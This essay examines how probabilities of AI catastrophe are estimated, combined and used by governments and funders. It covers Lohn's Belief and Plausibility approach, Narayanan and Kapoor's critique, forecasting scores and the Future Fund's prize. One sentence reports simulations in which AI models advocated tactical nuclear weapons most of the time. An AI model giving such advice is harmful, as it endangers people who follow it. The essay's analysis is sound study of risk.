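An enormous L doesn't necessarily make the most drastic precaution the best one. As L grows, the cost C stops mattering, and the decision depends on whether the policy raises or lowers the total chance of extinction. At a probability of 0.1%, the halt removes 0.05 percentage points of risk from AI. If AI would have helped to prevent pandemics or other disasters, and the halt raised the risk from those by 0.06 points, the halt would be a mistake because it would increase the total risk, and a larger L would make that increase more harmful.

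Unlimited gains cause the same problem as unlimited losses. When Growiec and Prettner set the coefficient of risk aversion at 0.7, with growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the value of the AI future becomes infinite. Their planner then prefers to build the AI unless immediate extinction is certain.

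## Reporting belief and plausibility instead of a probability

A decision rule can take any range of probabilities as its input, regardless of why the range is wide. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the reason matters, and that experts should report the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe as well as their estimate of its probability. Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that published the brief in May 2026. His method comes from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

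### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Someone who wants to know about rolling a star could get three different numbers:

- Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief in a star is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against the claim. You know that two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or about 67%.
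- A reasonable probability is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of hidden sides. If you turned the die over and found another star and two blanks, all three numbers would become 2/6. You still couldn't predict the roll, because it is random. Risk analysts call this uncertainty aleatoric. They call uncertainty about the hidden sides epistemic, because it comes from ignorance and you can remove it by looking at the die.

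Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance. He cites simulations by Kenneth Payne in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. More simulations would make that figure more precise, but experts still would not know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would follow an AI's advice.

A single probability can hide how little an expert knows. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the example of a system failure that any of three components could have caused. An expert on the first component gives it a 30% chance of being the cause and knows nothing about the other two. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so an analyst might give the other two 35% each, which is far more precise than the expert's knowledge supports. In evidence theory, the expert can assign the 70% to "one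 of the other two" without dividing it between them.

Someone who uses subjective probabilities could reply that 35% only describes how the expert should bet, and that someone who must bet now needs nothing more. This seems right for a single bet, but a government that could fund research first would also want to know how much that research could reduce its uncertainty.

### What a stated 25% can mean

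Lohn describes an expert's view with a triplet [C, N, I] that sums to one, where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I, which equals 1 − N. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, Dempster (2007) had already attached the same kind of triplet to every claim and called the third number "don't know".

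Lohn gets a probability from a triplet by ignoring I and calculating C/(C + N), so very different triplets can give the same probability. One expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which has no ignorance, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Another might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. The first expert claims to understand the risk well and thinks the rest is chance, while the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn also considers a third expert, who says "probability" but means Belief, and whose triplet is [0.25, 0, 0.75].

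Under the same method, two groups could have the same Belief even if their probabilities differed by a factor of 250, as the medians did at the start of the adversarial collaboration. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have a Belief of 0.05% and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility. He thinks these groups probably did differ in Belief, since the concerned participants cited past extinctions as evidence for the danger.

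The example depends heavily on the formula C/(C + N), which works badly when ignorance is high. Someone with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula gives a probability of 100%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a prior probability of 50%, but this doesn't match his formula. Updating a 50% prior on [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a probability of about 50%, while his formula gives 25%.

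Cobb and Shenoy, of the University of Kansas School of Business, compare two other ways to turn evidence into probabilities and find that the results differ qualitatively. The first divides the ignorance equally between the outcomes. The second, which they prefer, scales the outcomes' Plausibilities to add up to one. For Lohn's two groups, the first method gives 25% and 50%, and the second gives 33% and 50%, so the 250-fold difference shrinks to a factor of two or less. Under either method, the groups could still state 0.1% and 25% while sharing the same Belief, but the sceptics would have to claim almost no ignorance. An analyst therefore can't work out someone's triplet from a published P(doom) and has to ask for it.

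### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and neither admits any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, Lohn first multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

1. Both experts point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
2. Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
3. They point in opposite directions: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. This is the conflict.

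Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it sums to one. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03 / (1 − 0.29), or 0.042. There is no ignorance, so Plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead. This gives the combined triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

Discarding the conflict makes sense if the sources can't both be right. In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs Peacock, an 80% reliable witness, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, and Miss Scarlett, a 75% reliable witness, accuses Professor Plum. The chance that both are reliable would be 60%, but the jury can rule that out if there was only one murderer. Only Mrs Peacock is reliable in half of the remaining 40%, so Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 50% in Mustard's guilt.

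Dempster's rule is harder to justify for two AI experts who say 15% and 20%, because it gives a figure lower than either estimate. The rule treats each expert as a separate source of evidence, and here each source is mostly evidence against catastrophe. If ten experts all said 20%, the rule would combine their estimates into about one in a million. That might be right if each had found independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers and talked to each other.

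Yager's rule has a similar problem. Two experts who both say 20%, with no ignorance, have a conflict of 0.32 even though they agree. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a weighted geometric mean of each part of their triplets and rescales the results to sum to one. With equal weights and no ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 17.4% for the experts at 15% and 20%.

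The result also depends on how the analyst interprets the remaining 85% and 80%. The table gives the combined Belief and Plausibility for three interpretations. In the last one, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, and so multiplies C and N by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance.

| Interpretation of the remaining 85% and 80% | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule | Logarithmic pooling |
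|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% | 17.4% and 17.4% |
| Ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% | 17.4% and 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% | 5.2% and 75% |

Two similar estimates can therefore give a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32% and a Plausibility anywhere from 4.2% to 100%, depending on the rule. Lohn acknowledges that this variety is an important shortcoming, but he still thinks people who study AI risk should pay more attention to how they handle conflicting evidence. The table gives some support for that view, since an analyst who used only one rule would not see how much the results depended on it.

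### Paradoxes

The best-known problem with Dempster's rule is illustrated by an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, which Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

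A panel on AI could produce the same result. Suppose one expert is 99% sure of catastrophe, another is 99% sure of lasting prosperity, and each assigns the remaining 1% to AI progress stalling. Under Dempster's rule, a stall would be certain and catastrophe impossible. Yager's rule would give a Belief of 0.01% in a stall and count the other 99.99% as ignorance. Yager's result better reflects the experts' disagreement, but a policymaker could do very little with it.

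The result of Yager's rule can also depend on the order in which an analyst adds experts. If a third expert says 20% and the analyst adds this to the combined triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], Belief in catastrophe rises to 6.4%. Belief is 0.6% if the analyst combines all three experts at once. Yager's remedy, as Sentz and Ferson describe it, is to keep the conflict separate until every source has been combined, which gives the lower figure.

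Sentz and Ferson think Dempster's rule may be justified when the sources are reliable and their conflict is small or irrelevant. They think Yager's rule becomes more suitable as relevant conflict grows, but if it returns mostly ignorance, they advise asking whether to combine the sources at all. Published views on AI catastrophe often seem close to this case.

Another objection applies to Belief whichever rule produced it. Lohn quotes the remark in Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) that these methods "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of evidence theory, adds that the available ways of turning the evidence into decisions can't use that richness. He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, while someone who has to act usually needs the probability that the claim is true.

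Pearl illustrates the difference with an example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter decides by tossing a coin, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is. But Paul's Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. His Belief would rise to 50% if he learned which sandwich it was, whether ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay to find out, although the answer makes no difference to the chance of winning. A government that used Belief to decide which AI research to fund could make the same mistake.

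### When ignorance looks like danger

Lohn grants that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so lead to more aggressive policies. But almost any claim has a high Plausibility if there is little evidence against it. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7%, and no catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.9%. A minister who heard only the first number would be badly misled. The familiar vocabulary, which Lohn considers an advantage, could make this worse, because "plausible" in ordinary English suggests that a claim has something in its favour.

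Doubting the experts also raises Plausibility. When the analyst in the table decided that the experts were only 30% reliable, the Plausibility of catastrophe under Dempster's rule rose from 4.2% to 58%. If the experts were completely unreliable, it would be 100%. This fits the definition, since someone with no usable evidence can't rule anything out, but a lack of evidence would be a strange reason to halt AI development. Nobody has measured how reliable experts are about AI catastrophe, so the 30% would also be a guess.

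There is little reason to expect people to estimate Belief and Plausibility more accurately than probability, and Lohn says policymakers should be just as sceptical of these estimates. Analysts have had less practice with these quantities, although he thinks a source's reliability may sometimes be easier to judge than the truth of its claims. The estimates would also be hard to check afterwards. For example, an expert who reported a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% could call either outcome consistent with the forecast.

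### What the extra questions would add

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

These questions could be useful even if nobody calculated anything from the answers. David Thorstad argues that nobody has established a strong enough version of the instrumental convergence thesis. This is a reason to give catastrophe a low C, but it could leave a large I instead of a large N. A policymaker who asked for the evidence against catastrophe would learn whether a very low estimate rested on reasons to think AI will be safe or on the weakness of the arguments that it will be dangerous. Someone who gave a high estimate would have to say how much of it came from evidence and how much from being unable to rule out the danger.

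The wording of the question would matter, however. Lohn also offers a version that asks how certain the expert is that the catastrophe will happen and how certain that it won't. Someone whose probability is 25% may answer 25% and 75%, which leaves no ignorance and gives the policymaker no new information. Lohn prefers to ask about the strength of the evidence, which seems less likely to get this response. He knew of no study that had tried Belief and Plausibility on AI risk, so a first step would be to ask the same experts both versions and see whether their answers differ.

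For one expert and two outcomes, Belief and Plausibility contain no more numerical information than a plain interval. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% could be written as [0.1, 0.8, 0.1], and any triplet could be written as an interval from C to C + I. But Hinton probably didn't mean that he had strong evidence against extinction, which is what 0.8 would mean in the triplet. Lohn's questions have the advantage of defining what each end of the range means. An expert who gave an ordinary interval and explained the reasons for both ends would tell a policymaker just as much.

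A government that treats Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities still needs a decision rule for ranges. Combining experts' estimates may also make the two values unsuitable as limits. In the earlier example, Dempster's rule gave 4.2% for both, though neither expert had given a figure below 15%.

The gap is also harder to interpret after estimates are combined. Pearl argues that it measures neither how much the evidence conflicts nor how ignorant we are. Yager's rule shows part of the problem, because it adds conflict and ignorance together. The experts at 15% and 20% claimed to know everything relevant, yet their combined triplet, [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], is identical to one from a single expert who admits to 29% ignorance. More research might help the single expert, while the other two may first need to work out why they disagree. A policymaker would therefore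 learn more from a report that gave each expert's triplet and listed the conflict separately.

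## Whether unexplained probabilities can justify public policy

Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities, as long as they also describe their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think the evidence is so thin that governments should disregard the probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists when they wrote the essay, don't object to AI forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that it may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander, who defends giving probabilities to one-off events, such as a landing on Mars before 2050, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Their argument is only about public policy:

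1. A state that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain its grounds to them.
2. If those grounds include a probability, it must rest on past cases, on a theory, or on a forecaster's judgment.
3. AI extinction has no comparable past cases.
4. Nobody has a reliable theory of it.
5. Nobody can check a forecaster's judgment about it.

They conclude that no published probability of AI extinction can justify restricting people.

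### What a government has to explain

If two strangers announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for evidence when the subject is AI, because most of the probabilities they meet elsewhere come from an established method. Citizens can't opt out of a law based on such an estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, which would definitely disadvantage the people who benefit from such models in order to reduce a speculative risk.

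The principle is reasonable, but a government can often explain a policy without defending a particular number. To justify the hypothetical $10 billion safety programme, it only has to persuade citizens that the risk is above 0.025%. Many people could accept that without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 20%. To justify the halt, it would have to persuade them that the risk is above 2.5%, which a large share of informed people deny. The first premise is therefore a strong objection to costly restrictions but a much weaker one to cheap precautions.

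### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a set of past cases that statisticians call a reference class. Someone always has to decide which cases are similar enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the severity of this problem varies. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unprecedented in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

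To estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, people have proposed comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasting without a clear reference class in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the winter before the invasion, one magazine wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and a broadcaster ran a headline saying it would not. Metaculus users collectively gave an invasion a 34% chance on December 15, 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, before Russia invaded on February 24.

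The example shows that a crowd can make sense of conflicting news about an unusual event, and that a changing number can be more useful than a series of adjectives. But invasions have happened many times, this question had a deadline a year away, and the users could watch troops gathering at the border. The example therefore provides little evidence about forecasts of extinction by 2100.

Evidence can still bear on an event that has no reference class. In the discussion of *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one participant argues that superintelligence is more likely than usual to arrive in a decade when AI has already progressed surprisingly fast and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon. This seems right, but that evidence is about the arrival of superintelligence, and much of the difference between high and low estimates of catastrophe comes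 from disagreement about what happens afterwards.

### Theory

A theory can sometimes supply a probability even without past cases. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief that night at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the thief is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and that the thief's behaviour is otherwise predictable.

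The closest real case to this is an asteroid strike. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between impact energy and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, indicate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because the system is purely physical. An equivalent estimate for AI would require predicting technical progress and how governments respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't address loss of control.

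The structure of a model of AI catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's, is a kind of theory, but people still have to guess the inputs and how they are related. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) discusses another model, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity is doomed only if each of several ways of surviving fails. Suppose there are four ways, and someone with no idea how likely each is to fail gives each a 50% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the same weakness would defeat all four, it is 50%. Grossi argues that relationships of this kind make the probability higher than it first appears. An adequate theory would specify how the failures are related, but here the modeller has to supply that.

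Calculation can also make guesses look more solid than they are. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares AI forecasts with the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, which in the 1970s added charts and numbers to predictions that overpopulation would cause environmental collapse. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a seminar on forecasting, calls the effect "illusory objectivity". His warning is fair, but one famous failure can't show that AI models are wrong, and critics can at least find the assumptions in a model.

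A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that it is hard to say what doing nothing about AI risk would mean, because companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. By contrast, an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, so a government can use it to see what would happen if it did nothing. Climate scientists can likewise describe a future without efforts to cut emissions. Without such a baseline, two AI forecasters may disagree only because one assumes more safety work. This is a good reason to ask for separate estimates with and without a specified policy, as the Delphi study did, but it doesn't make every estimate useless.

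### Judgment, and the hundred million forecasts

The remaining option is to trust the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities feelings dressed up as numbers, citing the enormous spread of answers in the 2022 tournament. They were even less impressed by the participants' written reasons. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. In their view, appealing to judgment lets a forecaster avoid stating past cases or a theory, but the forecast still needs them.

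Even an excellent track record doesn't provide the explanation that the first premise requires, because a person can predict well without understanding the system at all. Recht (2026) makes this point in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* and adds that mathematicians can prove it. Nor does a good record always make up for the missing explanation. Someone who had called many elections correctly and then announced an alien landing would persuade nobody, because skill at one task needn't carry over to the other.

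Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary track records can't show who exaggerates very small risks. Forecasters usually receive one of two scores, both defined here so that lower is better. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event | Brier, no event | Brier, event |
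|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores only slightly worse than a forecast of one in a million, even though the two differ by four orders of magnitude.

In the essay's thought experiment, two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other also knows it but never reports less than 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

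The numbers are so large because a tiny advantage has to show through a lot of luck. Call the floor ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total. On those events, the perfect forecaster's expected advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score. Over all events, it is therefore proportional to ε² or ε³. Luck in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many. The number needed is then proportional to 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, which gives 10⁸ and 10¹². (These are rough scalings. Working out the constants gives about two billion and two trillion.)

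However, the result depends heavily on the set-up. If both people forecast the same events, as they would in most tournaments, luck affects their scores similarly and mostly cancels out in the comparison. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score, or about a thousand if every question concerns an event rarer than 1%. An evaluator could also ignore the scores and count how many of the events happen. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, but there would be only a 5% chance of that if 1% were right. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call systematic exaggeration of small risks undetectable.

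Their argument is stronger for AI extinction, because nobody can assemble 300 unrelated events that resemble it. A person whose 1% forecasts were accurate for floods and bank failures might still be badly wrong about AI. The main obstacle to checking anyone's judgment is this lack of comparable cases, so the fifth premise adds less to the third than the figure of a hundred million forecasts makes it seem.

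Forecasters can check some of the reasoning that leads to an extinction estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts on AI risk name earlier events that would change their estimates and arrange them in a branching diagram. In an example from Hickman, one of the paper's authors, you put the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. You both agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would raise your estimates, but you think such an attack has a 1% chance and she thinks it has an 80% chance. If the attack happens, you will be much more surprised than she will.

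The example contains an error that supports her case. She supposes that the attack would raise your estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the estimate you started with. Nobody could have noticed the contradiction if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely". Stating probabilities lets others find inconsistencies, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

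### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are inflated, and that averaging them won't help if forecasters share the same biases. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and a technology that powerful could plausibly change it for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, so people who worry about those risks may be more likely to take up forecasting.

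They also blame the scoring for inflated estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk has reason to choose a number towards the high end. More exactly, the best report is the mean of the values the forecaster considers possible. Someone who considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally likely should report about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. This is a weak argument that the estimates are inflated, since the mean is also the number that matters for expected losses.

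Published medians could also become anchors, because the next group of forecasters can do well at reciprocal scoring by starting from them and making small adjustments. Estimates would then move closer together without anyone having learned anything, though this would preserve a low median as easily as a high one.

The effect of selection is hard to judge without looking at who answered. People gave much lower answers when asked for odds, which is further evidence that some percentages are too high. But AI researchers' careers, and often their shares, depend on AI turning out well, which could make them underestimate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons for underestimation, though they find these less persuasive. They leave them out because nobody is using low estimates to argue for restrictions.

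They also write that if anyone's estimates deserve attention, the superforecasters' do, because trained forecasters have generally done better than specialists. That claim about trained forecasters fairly summarized earlier research, but it is weaker for AI, because the tournament's results up to 2025 show that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

### Who has to prove what

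Narayanan and Kapoor set aside underestimates because they think the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. In their view, those people have to justify the estimates and answer the charge of bias. If someone used low estimates to argue for restrictions, those estimates would need the same scrutiny.

Liberal states usually have to justify restrictions on speech or movement. That rule is less obviously right for an activity that may endanger others. A company that wants to sell a drug has to show that it is reasonably safe, and regulators don't first have to prove that it is harmful. If advanced AI is more like a drug than like speech, its developers would carry some of the burden of proof. Which comparison fits better depends partly on how dangerous AI is, so assigning the burden of proof can't fully replace estimating the risk.

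Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander challenged this in the comments on the essay, asking how they can be confident of it if nobody can predict how AI will go. Hickman makes a similar complaint and asks how much restrictions would increase the risk. In 2023, Semafor's *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil* had already introduced Narayanan and Kapoor as confident that AI poses no existential risk.

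In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of moving from "we have no idea" to "it'll be fine". Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite commit this fallacy, because they say explicitly that governments should act. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

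Their test is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a policy has other benefits worth B, such as fewer ordinary cyberattacks. It is worth its cost when B + prL is greater than C. If B alone is greater than C and the policy doesn't increase the risk, it passes at every probability, so nobody needs to estimate p. But the $10 billion programme has no other benefits, so it fails when p is zero, even though it is worth its cost at every estimate from 0.1% to 50%. The same test would rule out buying fire insurance, which has no benefit if the probability of fire is zero. Englander would add the opposite requirement, that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

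Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't remove it from the decision. A government that rejects the programme because the numbers are unreliable makes the same choice as one that puts the risk below 0.025%, and if it is wrong, its citizens are harmed, just as they would be by an unnecessary halt. Several readers of the essay made versions of this point, and Hickman says that everyone has an implicit model of what is worth worrying about. The point doesn't apply to a government that expects the policy to backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to. But their case against restrictions then depends on a prediction about r, which is no easier to ground in a reference class than P(doom) is.

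Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of events such as changes in benchmark scores, job losses or military spending on AI, which recur often enough to show who is good at predicting them. Even for these forecasts, a probability can be uninformative because of how the question defines the event. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but the question defined parity only by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

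### The dispute in autumn 2026

Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate of more than 10% revived the argument in September 2026. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) complains that people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume that it rests on expertise and data. Gold wants people like Hubinger to explain what could go wrong and leave out the number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also says that the figure makes an otherwise wild claim sound authoritative. She restates it as the chance of destruction "by 2030", which turns a ten-year estimate into one for about four years and shows how easily people lose track of an estimate's terms when they repeat it.

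Narayanan and Kapoor had described the same process in 2024, in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers that policymakers then turn back into vague fears, so that a regulator such as Lina Khan could call 15% optimistic. They preferred the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, which they disagreed with but admired for its bluntness. Words are vague too, however, which is a problem for Gold's remedy. Hickman cites a test in which 23 NATO officers gave widely different meanings to phrases such as "probably" and "highly unlikely". An official who hears that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether the speaker means 0.1% or 30%, and the two might call for different policies.

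Harford asked in October what P(doom) figures are for. People sometimes make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the predictions that came true. Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer saved himself by answering that he would die three days before the king. Such motives are reasons to be wary of a number from someone who gains by giving it, but the number may still be right.

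In Harford's better example, planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. The forecast may have been accurate, but they never asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew P(doom) was exactly 7% still wouldn't know whether to guard laboratories, power grids or AI companies' servers. But the planners' mistake was to forecast the wrong quantity. A forecast of the share of computing done on small machines would have helped them a great deal, and forecasts of particular AI disasters could also help a government. Harford sees some value in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, since we can observe those disasters and may learn something from them about larger ones.

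Narayanan and Kapoor have moved from criticising the numbers to collecting other evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet and people shouldn't treat it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which they call resilience the most neglected.

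Resilience measures fit their 2024 advice because a society benefits from recovering quickly from cyberattacks or epidemics, whatever the probability of extinction. People with a high P(doom) could support all such measures and still think them insufficient, because they fear an AI system that could overcome them.

Kapoor and colleagues also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, to provide an early warning. They think most tests overstate this progress because the tasks have easily checked answers. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. The researchers intend to repeat the trial as models improve. Unlike a forecast of extinction, each trial produces a result within months, and a government could decide in advance what it would do if reviewers began to accept the papers.

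## How funders have used the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to governments but not to charities, which don't restrict anyone and can act on any probability their donors find convincing. Two large funders of AI safety work published their own staff's probabilities of catastrophe and offered money to people who could change those estimates.

### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund was the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who ran it, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its assumptions about AI. He gave his probability for three questions and how far an argument would have to move each one to win a prize. The probabilities were his own rather than the team's, and he described them as odds at which he would bet on either side.

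| Question | Beckstead's probability | Limits for $500,000 | Limits for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% and 35% | 3% and 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% and 45% | 3% and 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Catastrophe meant extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Beckstead found Carlsmith's estimates (about 8% overall once such systems are feasible) reasonable but perhaps a little low.

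Beckstead wrote that moving past either limit would significantly alter the fund's thinking and could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He raised the possibilities that AI was "a misguided sideshow", that it deserved even more attention, and that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. But he didn't say which grants would stop at 7% or start at 35%, so the limits were not decision thresholds in the sense used earlier.

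Beckstead's limits were also close together compared with the published estimates. Assuming AGI by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters had given a median of 3% for extinction by 2200, and its AI experts 7%. Those figures left out lesser catastrophes, but a funder that adopted either median would have reached or come very near one of the limits without reading a new argument.

Some readers disliked the all-or-nothing limits. One suggested paying in proportion to how far an essay moved the probability, because if two essays each moved it halfway to a limit, at least one author might get nothing. Another replied that moving it a tenth of the way should be worth only about a hundredth as much to the funder as reaching the limit. This is right if the best budget changes in proportion to the probability and the harm from a wrong budget grows with the square of the error, because correcting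 the probability by δ is then worth an amount proportional to δ². But the first reader's complaint was also fair, because under the same rule two halfway corrections are each worth a quarter of the full value alone and the full value together.

The prize also didn't clearly reward arguments against using a single number. Before the contest, several academics had reviewed a report by Tom Davidson that Beckstead relied on for his AGI dates. Two of them wanted a wider range, or possibly an imprecise probability, and another was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure at all. In the discussion of the prize, Davidson answered that the reviewers had criticised the precision of his figure but hadn't shown that it was too high or too low. His reply was fair, but an essay that persuaded the fund to replace 15% with a range of 3% to 40% could have changed its grants without earning a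 large prize. So could an argument that grants can do little to reduce the risk, which one reader listed among the cases that seemed out of scope.

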